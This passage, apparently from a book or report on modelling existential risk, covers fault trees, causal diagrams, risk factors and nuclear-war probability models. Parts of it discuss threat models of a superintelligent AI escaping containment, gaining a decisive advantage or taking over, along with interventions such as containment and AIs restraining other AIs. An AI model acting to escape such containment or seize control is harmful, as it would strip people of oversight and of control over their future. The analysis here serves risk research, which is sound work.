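Preventing any one of these conditions would prevent the catastrophe. Barrett and Baum did not assign them probabilities, because many were so uncertain that estimating them properly would have taken much more research. If, for illustration, each had an independent 1 in 2 chance of holding, the chance of all six holding would be 1 in 64. But a developer who is careless about containment might well be careless about goals too. If conditions 3 and 4 always held or failed together, the chance of all six would be 1 in 32.

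The definition of the top event matters even more. Barrett and Baum assumed that a superintelligence with a decisive advantage is not in itself a catastrophe, even though humanity would have lost control of its own future, but they acknowledged that people could dispute this. Anyone who counts a permanent loss of human control as an existential catastrophe, as Sienicki and Sienicki do, should drop the last three conditions whenever the loss is permanent. The chance would then be 1 in 8, using the same invented figures.

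Lower layers break down some of the conditions. A seed AI could have a new design or be a digital copy of a human brain, and making the copy would require three successive steps to succeed. Containment fails only if limits on the takeoff fail and the resulting superintelligence also escapes the remaining restrictions. Humans could fail to make the goals safe because nobody tried, because the theory was wrong, because the engineers misapplied it, or because an adversary interfered. Barrett and Baum added an "other" box at many points for possibilities they had not thought of.

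Barrett and Baum drew five interventions as decision nodes: review boards for risky research, encouragement of safety research, enhancement of human abilities, restrictions built into the AI, and AIs that restrain other AIs. An arrow runs from each intervention to each failure it could affect. The node for safety research alone has 30 arrows, because the model distinguishes three approaches to making goals safe, five ways for each to fail, and two periods, before and during takeoff. They kept the arrows separate because the effects could differ. Persuading developers to attempt some safety work before takeoff might be fairly easy, whereas there might be no time to develop a missing theory once takeoff had begun. Separate arrows are reasonable, but anyone calculating the value of this one intervention would have to estimate 30 effects.

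Koessler and Schuett later judged that fault trees and event trees might be too simple on their own to give deep insight into catastrophic risks from AI, which also involve interacting economic and political factors. They thought variations on these trees could still be very useful.

### When nobody knows which gate to draw

The most unusual symbol in ASI-PATH is a gate labelled "AND/OR?". Developers could build safety measures into the seed AI before launch and take more during takeoff. Barrett and Baum used this label because they did not know whether either set of measures would be enough or both would be needed.

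The logic is easy to get backwards, because the tree shows failures. If either set would be enough, people fail only when both sets fail, so the gate is AND. If success requires both, a single failure is enough to ruin everything, so the gate is OR. Suppose each set has an independent 0.3 chance of failing:

AND: 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09

OR: 1 − 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.51

Two independent inputs with a probability of 0.3 each produce a risk of 9% through an AND gate and 51% through an OR gate. Barrett and Baum used a second gate of uncertain type to join four kinds of safety measure that developers could build in before launch. If each of the four had an independent 0.3 chance of failing, the result would be under 1% with an AND gate and 76% with an OR gate. An expert could estimate every probability in this part of the tree correctly but choose the wrong gate, and get the risk wrong by a factor of more than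 ninety.

Barrett and Baum suggest calculating the result for each combination of gates, perhaps with a probability for each. In the example with two inputs, giving AND and OR even odds produces an average risk of 0.30. That average may fairly summarize someone's uncertainty, but it's a poor guide to what to do. If the gate is AND, making one set of measures perfectly reliable reduces the risk to zero and makes the other set unnecessary. If the gate is OR, it only reduces the risk from 0.51 to 0.30, and the other set still needs work.

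The risk also depends on whether the failures are independent. If the analyst knows only that each of the two failures has a probability of 0.3, the risk could be anywhere from 0 to 0.3 with an AND gate and from 0.3 to 0.6 with an OR gate. If the failures always happen together, the risk is 0.3 with either gate.

### Causes and clues

Some people who draw arrows between risks don't intend them as causes. In 2021 and 2022, the Modeling Transformative AI Risks project mapped disagreements about catastrophic risk from advanced AI. According to its summary report, *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022), the project built on an earlier diagram by Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah. The inputs, which include progress in hardware, competition between developers, and analogies with other kinds of intelligence, lead to disputed hypotheses, such as whether AI will improve suddenly or gradually.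 Different programmes of safety research also affect these hypotheses. The outputs are failures, including a takeover by a misaligned AI and a slower loss of human control. Many of the boxes contain smaller diagrams, and the software can accept probabilities and calculate their consequences.

The project's members warn that an arrow from A to B means only that information about A changes the estimated probability of B. Some arrows also represent causes, but many do not. For example, someone might think that human intelligence evolved suddenly and therefore expect AI to improve suddenly too. They could then correctly draw an arrow from evolution to AI progress, although human evolution won't make future AI improve faster. This convention is sensible for mapping an argument. It becomes a problem only if a reader assumes that the arrow with the most influence on the final estimate is the best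 place to intervene.

Toby Ord (2024), in *The Precipice Revisited*, found both kinds of change when he reviewed how existential risks had developed since his book on the subject. He thought the risk from climate change had fallen for two reasons. Countries were no longer heading for the highest of four standard emissions scenarios, partly because people had acted on the problem. Scientists had also narrowed their estimate of climate sensitivity, which is roughly how much the planet would warm if carbon dioxide doubled from its pre-industrial level. The likely range had been 1.5 to 4.5°C for forty years, and it was now 2.5 to 4°C. Ord describes this second change as "not causal, but evidential", because people have learned that the worst values are less likely than they feared, while the climate's actual sensitivity has not fallen.

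Both discoveries justify a lower estimate of the risk, but only the change in emissions is evidence that an intervention worked. A foundation that judged its climate programme by the fall in the total estimate would wrongly credit the programme with the part of the fall that came from the discovery about physics.

Expert surveys can introduce the same confusion. Koessler and Schuett contrast causal mapping, in which people draw what influences what, with cross-impact analysis, in which experts estimate how likely each event is alone and how likely it is if each of the other events occurs. Cross-impact analysis establishes correlations. Even if the experts' estimates are accurate, they describe what to expect after learning that an event has occurred, which can differ from what would happen if someone made it occur.

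### Observing a hotline and installing one

In *A Probabilistic Calculus of Actions*, Pearl explains the difference with a barometer. A low reading is a reason to expect a storm, but pushing the needle down by hand is not. The ordinary rules for updating a probability treat the two cases alike, because the barometer reads the same in both.

A similar mistake is easier to make about a crisis hotline between rival states. Imagine 1,000 pairs of rivals. Half of the pairs distrust each other deeply. Distrust makes states less likely to set up a hotline, so 80% of the distrustful pairs lack one, compared with 20% of the others. Distrust also makes catastrophe more likely whether or not there is a hotline:

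| | No hotline | Hotline |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Distrust | 5% chance of catastrophe (400 pairs) | 4% (100 pairs) |
| Trust | 2% (100 pairs) | 1% (400 pairs) |

A researcher who counts catastrophes should expect about 22 among the 500 pairs without a hotline (4.4%), 20 of them among distrustful pairs, and about 8 among the 500 pairs with a hotline (1.6%). The hotline seems to lower the risk of catastrophe by 2.8 percentage points.

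Installing a hotline actually lowers the risk by 1.0 percentage point, which is the difference in both rows of the table. The other 1.8 points appear because most pairs without hotlines are distrustful. If a government gave a hotline to every pair without one, expecting their risk to fall from 4.4% to 1.6%, the risk would fall only to 3.4%.

Pearl's notation keeps the two questions apart. P(catastrophe | hotline) is the probability of catastrophe for a pair that someone has observed to have a hotline. P(catastrophe | do(hotline)) is the probability if someone installs a hotline, whatever the relations between the states. Both are averages of the risk under distrust and the risk under trust, but with different weights:

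P(catastrophe | hotline) = 0.04 × 0.2 + 0.01 × 0.8 = 0.016

P(catastrophe | do(hotline)) = 0.04 × 0.5 + 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.025

The weights in the first line are 0.2 and 0.8 because only a fifth of the pairs with hotlines are distrustful. In the second line they are 0.5 and 0.5 because half of all pairs would still be distrustful if hotlines were installed everywhere. The corresponding figures without a hotline are 0.044 and 0.035. On the diagram, do(hotline) means erasing the arrow from distrust to hotline and leaving everything else unchanged. Distrust then no longer affects who has a hotline, so having one is no longer evidence about distrust.

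The same pattern can even make something that has no effect look beneficial. Heckerman and Shachter give a standard example in *A Decision-Based View of Causality*. If a gene caused both lung cancer and the desire to smoke, smokers would get more cancer, but starting to smoke would not increase anybody's risk. *A cubical formalisation of topos causal models* (2026) includes a computer-checked proof for the extreme case, in which a common cause completely determines two variables. Observing one of them makes the other certain, but setting it does not change the other's probability.

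### The direction of an arrow

More data would not necessarily settle the value of the hotline. *Reconciling Causality and Statistics* (2020) points out that two different causal models can generate the same probabilities. Suppose the lack of a hotline makes states distrust each other, rather than distrust keeping them from setting one up. Reversing that arrow changes neither the 1,000 pairs nor any number in the table. But installing a hotline would now also make most distrustful pairs trust each other, and it really would be worth 2.8 points.

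Two analysts could therefore agree on every probability and still differ almost threefold in their estimates of the intervention's value. To settle this, they would need evidence about the direction of the arrow, such as whether trust improved after states installed hotlines or whether states installed hotlines only after relations had improved. Causation could easily run in both directions. Assigning hotlines at random would help, because it would remove the actual effect of distrust on hotlines as well as the arrow in the diagram, but no one will assign nuclear hotlines that way.

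A causal diagram makes the problem manageable if its arrows are right. Pearl shows in *A Probabilistic Calculus of Actions* that once the values of a variable's direct causes are known, it no longer matters whether someone set the variable or observed it. If distrust is the only cause of missing hotlines that also affects the risk, the researcher can compare pairs with and without hotlines, first among distrustful pairs and then among trusting ones. Both comparisons give a difference of 1 point. They may still be wrong if another such cause went unrecorded.

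The do() operation also assumes that an action replaces whatever normally determines the variable with a fixed value and leaves the rest of the model unchanged, as *The Do-Calculus Revisited* (Pearl, 2012) states more formally. Real actions often have side effects. Heckerman and Shachter give the example of making someone wealthy by giving them a large sum of money they know to be stolen. Most people would be unhappy about where the money came from, so their reaction would be a poor guide to how wealth affects happiness. A hotline could have similar side effects. Long negotiations over it might build trust, in which case 1.0 point would be too low, and a hotline imposed by a stronger ally might cause resentment. The node's definition should therefore specify how the hotline would come about.

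### Which notations can support a claim about an intervention

A fault tree can support a claim about how much an intervention would help if the lower events really produce the higher ones, the gates are correct, and the intervention affects only the failures whose probabilities the analyst changed. For example, perfect quarantine would reduce the chance of an escape from the laboratory to 1%, because sterilisation would still have a 1% chance of breaking down. If the laboratory achieved perfect quarantine by moving staff away from the sterilising equipment, the 1% would be too low. A bow-tie can support the weaker claim that a control could interrupt a particular cause or consequence. It can't show how much the control would help unless somebody adds numbers and allows for interactions.

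A Bayesian network is reliable for updating beliefs if its probabilities are right, whatever its arrows mean. Using it to predict the effect of an action also requires that the arrows represent causes, at least on the paths relevant to that action. MTAIR's diagram as a whole doesn't meet this condition, though parts of it may.

Heckerman and Shachter argue that influence diagrams are adequate for making decisions even when their arrows are not causal. Suppose someone bets on heads or tails with a fair coin, and the diagram has no node for the coin. The bet determines whether the person wins a particular toss, but the diagram needs no arrow from the bet to winning, because the probability of winning is correctly given as 1 in 2 for either choice. The result for the hotline likewise depends on the probabilities entered for each choice. It will be 1.0 point if the analyst asks what would happen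 after each decision, but 2.8 if the analyst copies in the historical rates for states with and without hotlines.

Pearl objects in *A Probabilistic Calculus of Actions* that this approach requires the analyst to foresee every action and give each one its own node. If the arrows are causal, an analyst can use one diagram to predict the effects of actions that nobody had in mind when drawing it. He also observes that most decision analysts assume causal arrows in practice, although the theory permits other kinds. His approach seems better suited to existential risk, where new proposals keep appearing, but it depends on getting the arrows right.

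The diagrams of Aird and colleagues have no probabilities, but their causal arrows can still rule out some effects. Setting a variable can affect only what lies downstream of it, so publication rules do not affect the path that leads directly from research to an accident. That conclusion requires that no arrow is missing. For example, if secrecy also kept laboratories from learning about each other's accidents, publication rules could affect the risk of an accident.

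## Telling risk factors from interventions

In the hotline example, distrust between rival states made catastrophe more likely and a hotline made it less likely. Distrust is a risk factor, a condition that raises the probability of existential catastrophe but need not cause it directly. Installing a hotline is an intervention, because a particular government can decide to do it and pay for it. A diagram can show both as nodes with arrows into the same step, which makes them easy to confuse. Someone who confuses them may work on a condition because it is dangerous, without asking whether they could change it.

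### Ord's definition and measure

Toby Ord set out the idea of an existential risk factor in chapter 6 of *The Precipice* (2020). *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) restates his definition of a risk factor as a situation or event that may not be an existential risk itself, but that can make an existential catastrophe more likely or leave people less able to respond to one. A security factor makes such a catastrophe less likely. Ord took the idea from research on global health, where researchers estimate both how much illness heart disease causes and how much illness would disappear if nobody smoked. Some patients are counted in both estimates.

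His measure is the amount by which total existential risk would change if the factor moved from its present level to its lowest or highest level:

possible reduction = P(catastrophe | present level) − P(catastrophe | lowest level)

possible increase = P(catastrophe | highest level) − P(catastrophe | present level)

Ord means these probabilities causally. In *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*, an 80,000 Hours podcast interview, he asks how much risk would remain if someone could press a button that ruled out war between great powers for the coming century. Pressing the button would set the variable, as Pearl's do() operator does, so the question concerns the effect of preventing war rather than the level of risk in centuries that happen to be peaceful.

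Ord roughly guesses that the button would remove about a tenth of the total existential risk this century, which he puts at 1 in 6. Great-power war therefore accounts for about 1 in 60, or 1.7 percentage points. He puts the risk from asteroids far below 1%. Yet he noticed that people worried about existential risk tend to see asteroid researchers as part of their field, but not people who work to ease tension between China and America.

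The guess of a tenth combines the chance of a war with the harm it would do. Suppose, with invented figures, that there is a 1 in 4 chance of a great-power war this century and that a war would make existential catastrophe 1.5 times as likely as it would be without one. If the total risk today is 16.7%, it would be 14.8% with war ruled out and 22.2% with war certain. The possible reduction is 1.9 points, close to Ord's figure, and the possible increase is 5.6 points. Preventing a war that is already likely would therefore reduce the risk by much more than 1.9 points.

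The contributions of different factors do not have to add up to the total risk. Suppose a catastrophe can happen only if there is both a great-power war and a breakdown of global governance. Removing either one removes the whole risk, so each contributes 100% and the sum is 200%. Each figure applies only while the other factor is still present, so once war is impossible, repairing governance does not reduce this risk any further.

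Weak global governance is harder to measure than war, because its lowest level isn't obvious. If the opposite of weak governance is a single world authority with unlimited power, then pressing the button might create the permanent dictatorship that Ord counts as an existential catastrophe. The factor needs a narrower definition, such as the inability of governments to agree on and enforce safety rules, before anyone can say how much risk it contributes.

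### Where a factor sits in a diagram

Some factors act before the first event on a path. Ord told Andy Fitch, in an interview for the Los Angeles Review of Books, that great-power war was the background to the development of the atomic bomb and that friction between great powers drove the Cold War nuclear build-up. On a diagram, an arrow runs from war to the weapons programme, where the path to catastrophe starts.

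Other factors weaken a barrier that a danger has to get past later. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen give the example of misinformation during a pandemic. It can reduce public trust and so make quarantine, masks and mass vaccination less effective, though it doesn't create the virus. In a Bayesian network, the analyst draws an arrow from misinformation to "global pandemic" and enters a higher probability of a pandemic, given an outbreak, when misinformation is widespread. It would be more natural to draw an arrow from misinformation to the arrow between "outbreak" and "global pandemic", but a Bayesian network doesn't allow an arrow to point at another arrow.

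A factor can also affect many paths at once. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues point out that a regional war can hinder international cooperation, and so weaken many defences, even if it never grows into a global catastrophe. Weak governance also affects many paths, because governments that can't cooperate may fail to ban a dangerous experiment, share vaccines or store food.

The effect on a single path can be larger than it looks. Suppose weak governance raises each of the three probabilities in the formula p = c × g × e by a fifth:

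(1.2 × c) × (1.2 × g) × (1.2 × e) = 1.728 × p

Three increases of 20% make extinction by this path 73% more likely. In the careless world described earlier, the risk would rise from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 58,000. If governance is already weak, then by the same figures fixing it would cut the risk by 42%, since 1 ÷ 1.728 is about 0.58. A specialist who studied only laboratory safety or only food stores would see a 20% change and might reasonably decide that something else mattered more.

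The multiplication can't push a probability above 1. For a large asteroid, g is already close to 1, so bad governance can hardly raise it. Even if the other two factors each still rise by a fifth, the risk rises by only about 44%.

Global catastrophes are themselves risk factors, because one disaster can damage the defences against the next. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues illustrate this with the deadliest accident in aviation history, a collision between two planes on a runway in Tenerife. A terrorist attack at another airport had forced planes to divert there, and the congestion kept them from using separate routes for taxiing and take-off. The attack could not have caused the collision by itself, but it removed the precaution that would normally have prevented one.

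Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen draw a graph of such relationships, running from the AI systems of 2022, through effects on power and information, to the main existential risks. They give great-power war no node of its own and represent it with coloured arrows that connect relations between states to nuclear and biological risk. An AI arms race also appears as arrows, one to the risk from unsafe advanced AI and another to a box for general factors, because a race could divert money and attention from other dangers. The graph makes it easy to see that one cause contributes to several risks. It would be awkward for planning, though, because someone who wanted to add mediation between states would have no "war" node to connect it to. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen describe their proposal as a hypothesis and mostly leave out AI's benefits, so the graph can't show whether AI raises or lowers total existential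 risk.

### Why a large factor can be a poor target

A description of an intervention names someone who acts and something they could pay for, as in "The Swiss government hosts annual talks between American and Chinese generals." We can therefore compare the intervention with other uses of the same money. We can't do this with "great-power conflict", which describes a state of the world.

Ord's measure gives the benefit of reducing a factor to its lowest level, which hardly anyone can do. Suppose two programmes cost the same. One reduces the contribution of great-power war by a thousandth, which lowers existential risk by about 0.0017 percentage points on Ord's estimate. The other halves a minor factor that contributes only 0.05 points, which lowers the risk by 0.025 points. The second programme reduces the risk by about fifteen times as much, although the factor it targets contributes about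 thirty times less.

Whether a risk factor is a good target for intervention also depends on who would act on it, so the same factor can be a good target for one actor and a poor one for another. A president who could withdraw missiles from a border may have no better way to reduce existential risk than improving relations with a rival, but a foundation with three employees probably has better options.

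Breaking a large factor into parts can turn it into something an identifiable person could change. For example, no one controls global governance as a whole, but someone sets the budget of the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans such weapons. When Ord wrote his book, that budget was $1.4 million a year, less than he says an average McDonald's restaurant costs to run. A few governments could easily double it, but extra staff would reduce the risk only if they could do something that discourages or exposes a weapons programme. Someone could investigate how much the extra staff would help, which is hard to do for better governance in general.

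Ord worries about how people will use his own concept. He told 80,000 Hours that education may well be a security factor, as may many other things that everybody already considers important. People who care about existential risk could then turn to generally worthwhile causes, where one more person makes little difference, and neglect specific dangers that almost nobody is studying. The factor they chose might be small, or it might be very large but subject to so many other influences that their own work would hardly change it. He also thought that avoiding the concept altogether left the field too insular.

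### Actions that help on one path and harm on another

An intervention can lower one probability and raise another. Traffic restrictions during a pandemic slow the spread of disease, but Cotton-Barratt and colleagues note that they might also slow research on a treatment that would make the disease non-fatal. The restrictions might also incidentally hinder terrorists. People who expect punishment for creating a catastrophic risk have a reason not to create one, but also a reason to hide it if they do.

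Global coordination is a more important case. It can help governments to contain an outbreak, but the same paper warns that it can also make countries more dependent on each other, so that a failure in one place spreads. Growing specialisation and interdependence may also weaken resilience, because a region that imports its fuel, medicine and spare parts will struggle to recover alone. Suppose a programme of closer integration lowers g by 30% for pandemics and raises e by 30% for every risk. For pandemics the net effect is

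0.7 × 1.3 = 0.91

so extinction by that path becomes 9% less likely. For large asteroids, g stays close to 1 whatever governments do, and the only effect is the 30% increase. If pandemics pose a risk of 100 in a million and asteroids 1 in a million, the programme removes 9 in a million and adds 0.3, and is clearly worthwhile. But these figures are invented, and a slightly larger effect on e would reverse the result for pandemics too. It might be possible to get the benefit without the cost, for example by sharing disease data while keeping food production local.

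Human enhancement raises the same problem in Barrett and Baum's model of catastrophe from artificial superintelligence, where it is one of the five interventions. More capable researchers might be better at giving an AI safe goals, but they might also be better at building the seed AI, perhaps before anyone had worked out how to make it safe. If enhancement cut the chance that human safety efforts fail from 50% to 40%, and raised the chance that people create a seed AI from 50% to 60%, the two changes would nearly cancel, leaving the risk 4% lower. If the chance of creating a seed AI rose to 65% instead, the risk would be 4% higher. Hardly anybody could estimate the effect of enhancement on either probability to within five points, so on these assumptions a funder can't use the model to decide whether to support it. It might be more useful to ask who would be enhanced, since enhancing only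 safety researchers would probably have a different effect.

This kind of doubt can go too far. Critics of shelters sometimes say that leaders who expect to survive a nuclear war will be more willing to start one. Ord replies that such reactions usually cancel only part of a safety measure's benefit, and do net harm mainly when something looks far safer than it is. He would rather ask whether a measure helps on balance than reject it because someone can imagine it backfiring. This seems right for shelters, since few leaders would think they make nuclear war acceptable. It is less reassuring for human enhancement, where the harm comes from the abilities themselves, not from anyone feeling too safe.

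### Specific risks or shared factors

Improving asteroid deflection helps against one danger, better rules for all risky research help against a class of dangers, and better global governance might help against nearly all of them. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues treat these as points on a spectrum and say it is an open question where additional money would do the most good.

Liu, Lauta and Maas (2018) take a fairly general approach. They separate a hazard, which does the damage, from vulnerability, the weakness in society that lets it do so, and exposure, how far people and systems are within its reach. In a volcanic winter, the dust is the hazard. The world's reliance on a few grain-growing regions is a vulnerability, and the number of people who eat that grain is part of the exposure. Nobody can stop a supervolcano yet, but governments could store food or diversify crops. The approach also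 broadens the search for paths to catastrophe. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen cite Liu, Lauta and Maas's argument that even narrow AI, which handles only limited tasks, could pose an existential risk.

A strong reason to reduce vulnerability is that doing so may help against hazards nobody has thought of. A plan to deflect asteroids does nothing about an unknown danger, whereas a store of food might help. But the food wouldn't help if the unknown danger were a hostile superintelligence.

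*Beyond Simple Existential Risk* criticises *The Precipice* for estimating total risk by adding up hazards that it treats as nearly independent. It also objects that research programmes then divide their fellows along the same lines, into AI, climate change, biosecurity and nuclear weapons. Ord had made a similar complaint about silos and offered risk factors as a remedy, but they are only a partial one. Varying one condition at a time measures its effect on total risk, but several must be varied together to measure how they affect each other.

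The disagreement is sharpest over climate change. Researchers at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk consider it a much bigger existential risk than Ord does, largely because of its indirect effects. Ord agrees that it matters more as a risk factor than as a direct cause, and told 80,000 Hours that it might contribute between 0.1% and 1% as a factor. He is sceptical of stories in which two disasters coincide, because if each has a 1 in 100 chance and they are independent, both happen only 1 time in 10,000.

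Ord illustrates the difficulty with a 1 in 20 chance of extreme warming that would multiply some other risk by ten. If the other risk is natural pandemics, which he thinks pose an existential risk of about 1 in 10,000 this century, the warming adds less than 0.005 percentage points. He puts the risk from engineered pandemics at 1 in 30. If the ordinary strain of dealing with climate change raised that risk by a tenth, it would add about 0.33 points, more than seventy times as much. On his numbers, a small proportional increase in a large risk can therefore matter far more than a tenfold increase in a small one. He mentions strained international relations as a possible mechanism, and invites others to work out more frightening combinations.

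The objection to Ord's arithmetic is that disasters may not be independent. In Tenerife, the chance of a collision depended heavily on the earlier attack. If two disasters each have a 1 in 100 chance and are independent, both happen 1 time in 10,000. If the first raises the chance of the second to 1 in 5, both happen 1 time in 500. Ord accepts that correlation could change the result but doubts that climate change and pandemics are correlated strongly enough. Settling this would require evidence of how much warming weakens health systems or cooperation, rather than more stories.

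Other critics of Ord's chapter accept that risk factors are a useful idea but say he gives no way to combine them with his other tests. One person might put AI first because its direct risk is largest and it may give no warning, while another might put nuclear war first because it could come sooner and would leave humanity more vulnerable to other risks. Both can cite the chapter, but Ord doesn't say how much weight each consideration deserves. The critics also complain that he hardly tries to estimate how easy each risk is to reduce. He suggests spending in proportion to each risk's contribution when people have no idea which is easier to reduce, but people often do have some idea. For instance, the science of pandemics is much better understood than how to control advanced AI.

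If two people agreed on how much each available action would lower total existential risk, they wouldn't need separate weights for suddenness, timing and indirect effects, because their estimates would already include them. Ord's common scale makes it possible in principle to compare actions this way, but it doesn't supply the estimates, and he says that the size of a risk is not enough to decide which risk should get the most attention.

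The same critics doubt that anyone can estimate unprecedented risks well, and propose raising humanity's resilience to an acceptable level before working on specific risks. They compare this with banks, which would have earned less before 2008 but survived the crash if they had prepared for losses they had modelled as very unlikely. The comparison supports keeping some reserves, but it helps less in deciding how much resilience is enough. A shelter stocked for two years would be adequate for some catastrophes but not for a ten-year winter, so someone still has to judge which catastrophes are worth preparing for.

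### Broad and path-specific measures for AI

Chin's 2025 model of AI risks applies both approaches to the same six risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; sudden loss of control over AI; gradual loss of control; environmental damage; and geopolitical conflict. The first part describes each risk along seven dimensions and attaches measures to the features that risks share.

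| Dimension | What it distinguishes | Example of a broad measure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Intent | Deliberate harm or accident | Identity checks on customers, to deter misuse |
| Competency | An AI that succeeds at something harmful or fails at something useful | Tests for dangerous capabilities |
| Entity | Humans, AIs or both as the source | Building AIs that do not act on their own |
| Polarity | One agent or many interacting agents | Mapping how the agents interact |
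| Linearity | A straight chain of causes or a web with feedback | Safety analysis of the whole system |
| Reach | Harm to those involved or to outsiders | Assessing the impact on outsiders |
| Order | A direct effect or a consequence of an earlier effect | Evaluating AI in real-world use |

The second part shows one scenario for each risk as a sequence of steps and identifies places to interrupt it. In the biological scenario, a malicious person uses an AI design tool to create and release a pathogen. Developers could limit what the tool can do, and health authorities could make a pandemic less likely or less severe. In the cyber scenario, the later measures are stronger computer defences and ways to limit the damage from a successful attack.

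These two risks have the same profile in six of the seven dimensions. They differ in that weapons require human attackers, while an AI might carry out a cyberattack without them. Customer checks and capability tests therefore make sense for both, but vaccines don't protect against malware. A company that used only the dimensions would miss the measures that work late on a particular path. If it used only the scenarios, it might set up separate identity checks for biology and for hacking when one system would do.

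A measure can be broad in this sense without being aimed at a risk factor. A customer check helps against several risks because those risks all involve deliberate misuse, but it doesn't make people less malicious or governments more cooperative.

Gradual loss of control starts with AI that can do many kinds of useful work. Chin thinks it would be difficult to act at that stage because people want the technology, and so places most of the measures later, in how society adopts AI and provides for people whose jobs disappear. In the geopolitical scenario, a race to develop AI raises tension between states until almost any incident could start a war. That tension is a risk factor in Ord's sense, and the measures against it concern diplomacy more than AI development. Each scenario is only one way a risk could unfold, and none has probabilities, so the model can be used to find measures for each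 step but not to decide which step to work on first. Chin also analyses the six risks separately, although an international race that makes war more likely could also lead developers to neglect safety, which would raise the risk of losing control.

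## Where the probabilities come from

Probabilities for the steps of Chin's scenarios could come from three kinds of source. Incident records show how often something has happened. Models of physical or social processes calculate how often it should happen, given assumptions about how those processes work. The rest have to come from expert judgement. On paths to existential catastrophe, records usually cover only the early steps.

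A simple model by the cryptographer Martin Hellman shows where the records run out. Baum, de Neufville and Barrett (2018), in *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War*, describe it as a product of four factors:

yearly rate of full-scale nuclear war = rate of initiating events × P(crisis | initiating event) × P(nuclear weapon used | crisis) × P(full-scale war | weapon used)

Hellman counted three events in about 50 years that could have led to a crisis like the one over Cuba in 1962, one of which did. This gives 0.06 a year for the first factor, the rate of such events, and about 0.33 for the second, the probability that one leads to a crisis. No such crisis has led to the use of a nuclear weapon, so he tried values from 0.1 to 0.5 for each of the other two factors. Multiplying the four factors gives a range from about 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 200 a year, and this 25-fold spread comes entirely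 from the last two. Baum and colleagues think Hellman should have used ranges for the first two factors as well, since with slightly different luck there might have been one initiating event, or five.

They also point out that if a large nuclear war had killed nearly everyone, hardly anybody would be left to study the record. People who look back will therefore nearly always find a history without such a war, even if the risk was high, so they should be less reassured by it than by 70 years without a plane crash.

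### Two models of nuclear war

Researchers at GCRI have built two more detailed models. *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) presents the earlier one, which covers a single route in which the United States or Russia mistakes a false alarm for an attack and launches what it believes is a counterattack. The model's fault tree follows the American warning procedure and assumes that Russia's is similar. When one sensor system indicates a launch, operators investigate. If a second kind of sensor confirms it, officers assess the threat. If they are confident enough, they brief the president, who must decide before incoming missiles could disrupt a response. During a crisis, an alarm from one sensor may go to the president if nobody can explain it in time.

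The inputs come from very different places:

| Input | Source | What it contains |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First alarms | US records, 1977–1983 | 43 to 255 a year |
| Confirmed alarms | The same records | None in four of the years, two in each of the other three |
| US–Russian crisis | Hellman's count | Most likely 0.02 a year, with a range from 0 to 0.06 |
| Alarm unexplained when time runs out | A model of how fast operators resolve alarms | Assumed times for resolving an alarm and for deciding |
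| Nuclear terrorism that looks like an attack by the other country | A survey of security experts, plus assumptions | Most common estimate: a 5% chance of some nuclear attack within ten years |
| Leaders launch after a serious alarm | History | One known case, the Norwegian research rocket of 1995, and no launch |

The fourth input shows what a process model can add. If operators need y minutes on average to resolve an alarm, and leaders have w minutes to decide, the model gives

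P(alarm still unexplained) = e^(−w/y)

If an average alarm took 3 minutes to resolve and there were 6 minutes to decide (both figures are invented), 14% of alarms would still be unexplained when time ran out. With 15 minutes to decide, fewer than 1% would be. Barrett and colleagues therefore suggest moving missile submarines away from the other country's coast, so that their missiles would take longer to arrive. In the model, the median yearly risk falls from 0.9% to 0.5% if one country does this credibly, and to 0.3% if both do. But the formula assumes a particular distribution of resolution times, which they say needs checking against data. A modest error about the few alarms that take unusually long to explain could change the result a lot, because those are the dangerous ones.

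For a step that has never failed, the model starts by treating every probability of failure from 0 to 1 as equally likely, then updates on n, the number of times the step could have failed but did not. The average estimate of that probability is then 1/(n + 2). One serious alarm without a launch gives 1 in 3, and ten would give 1 in 12. These figures mostly reflect how few cases there have been and are weak evidence of how presidents behave. Under the same rule, if there have been fewer confirmed alarms than the records suggest, the model has fewer harmless ones to update on and gives each a higher chance of reaching the president. Halving the assumed rate of false alarms therefore reduces the estimated risk by less than half.

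Barrett and colleagues ran the model 10,000 times, drawing each uncertain input from its range every time. Their June 2013 preprint gives the yearly probability of inadvertent war under two assumptions:

| | Mean | Median | 90% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leaders might launch even in calm periods | 2% | 0.9% | 0.02% to 7% |
| Leaders would launch only in a crisis | 1% | 0.3% | 0.001% to 5% |

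The first interval spans a factor of 350 and the second a factor of 5,000. If the yearly probability stayed constant for a century, the first would mean a 2% to 99.9% chance of war over that century. History does little to narrow this range, because according to Barrett and colleagues, 37 years without an inadvertent war are enough to reject, with 95% confidence, only estimates above 8% a year. They expect that some of their inputs are too high, but that the total may still be too low because the model leaves out many ways for the system to fail. They put more weight on the ranges and trends than on any particular value.

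The 2018 model tries to cover every route to nuclear war between states. It has 14 scenarios in two branches:

rate of nuclear war = rate of threats × P(intentional first strike | threat) + rate of false beliefs of attack × P(launch | false belief)

In the six scenarios of the first branch, a direct war, a proxy war or a crisis escalates, either intentionally or inadvertently. The other eight start with a false alarm or with a nuclear explosion that is not an act of war, such as an accident. Baum and colleagues also compiled 60 historical incidents, including the Second World War, and matched them to the scenarios.

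"A Model for the Probability of Nuclear War" omits probabilities by design. Counting past incidents gives some idea of how often a path to nuclear war begins, but estimating how often it would end in war means judging how close each incident came. Experts disagree even about the best-known cases. By some accounts, the Soviet submarine officer Vasili Arkhipov prevented the launch of a nuclear torpedo during the Cuban missile crisis, while by others the crew never came close to launching it. Leaving the numbers out seems right, although it means that nobody can use the model to identify which of its 14 scenarios is the most dangerous.

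Both models stop when the war starts. To estimate the probability of existential catastrophe, an analyst would also have to model the number of weapons used, the soot from burning cities, the lost harvests and the survivors' chances of recovery. Physical models can help with the soot and the harvests. *Nuclear War as a Global Catastrophic Risk*, a 2019 article, notes that nuclear winter may kill more people than blast, radiation and fallout, and calls the consequences of nuclear war highly uncertain. It also flatly denies that nuclear war is an existential risk. That denial is hard to reconcile with the uncertainty, because even a small chance of extinction or permanent collapse would make nuclear war an existential risk.

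### Carlsmith's six premises

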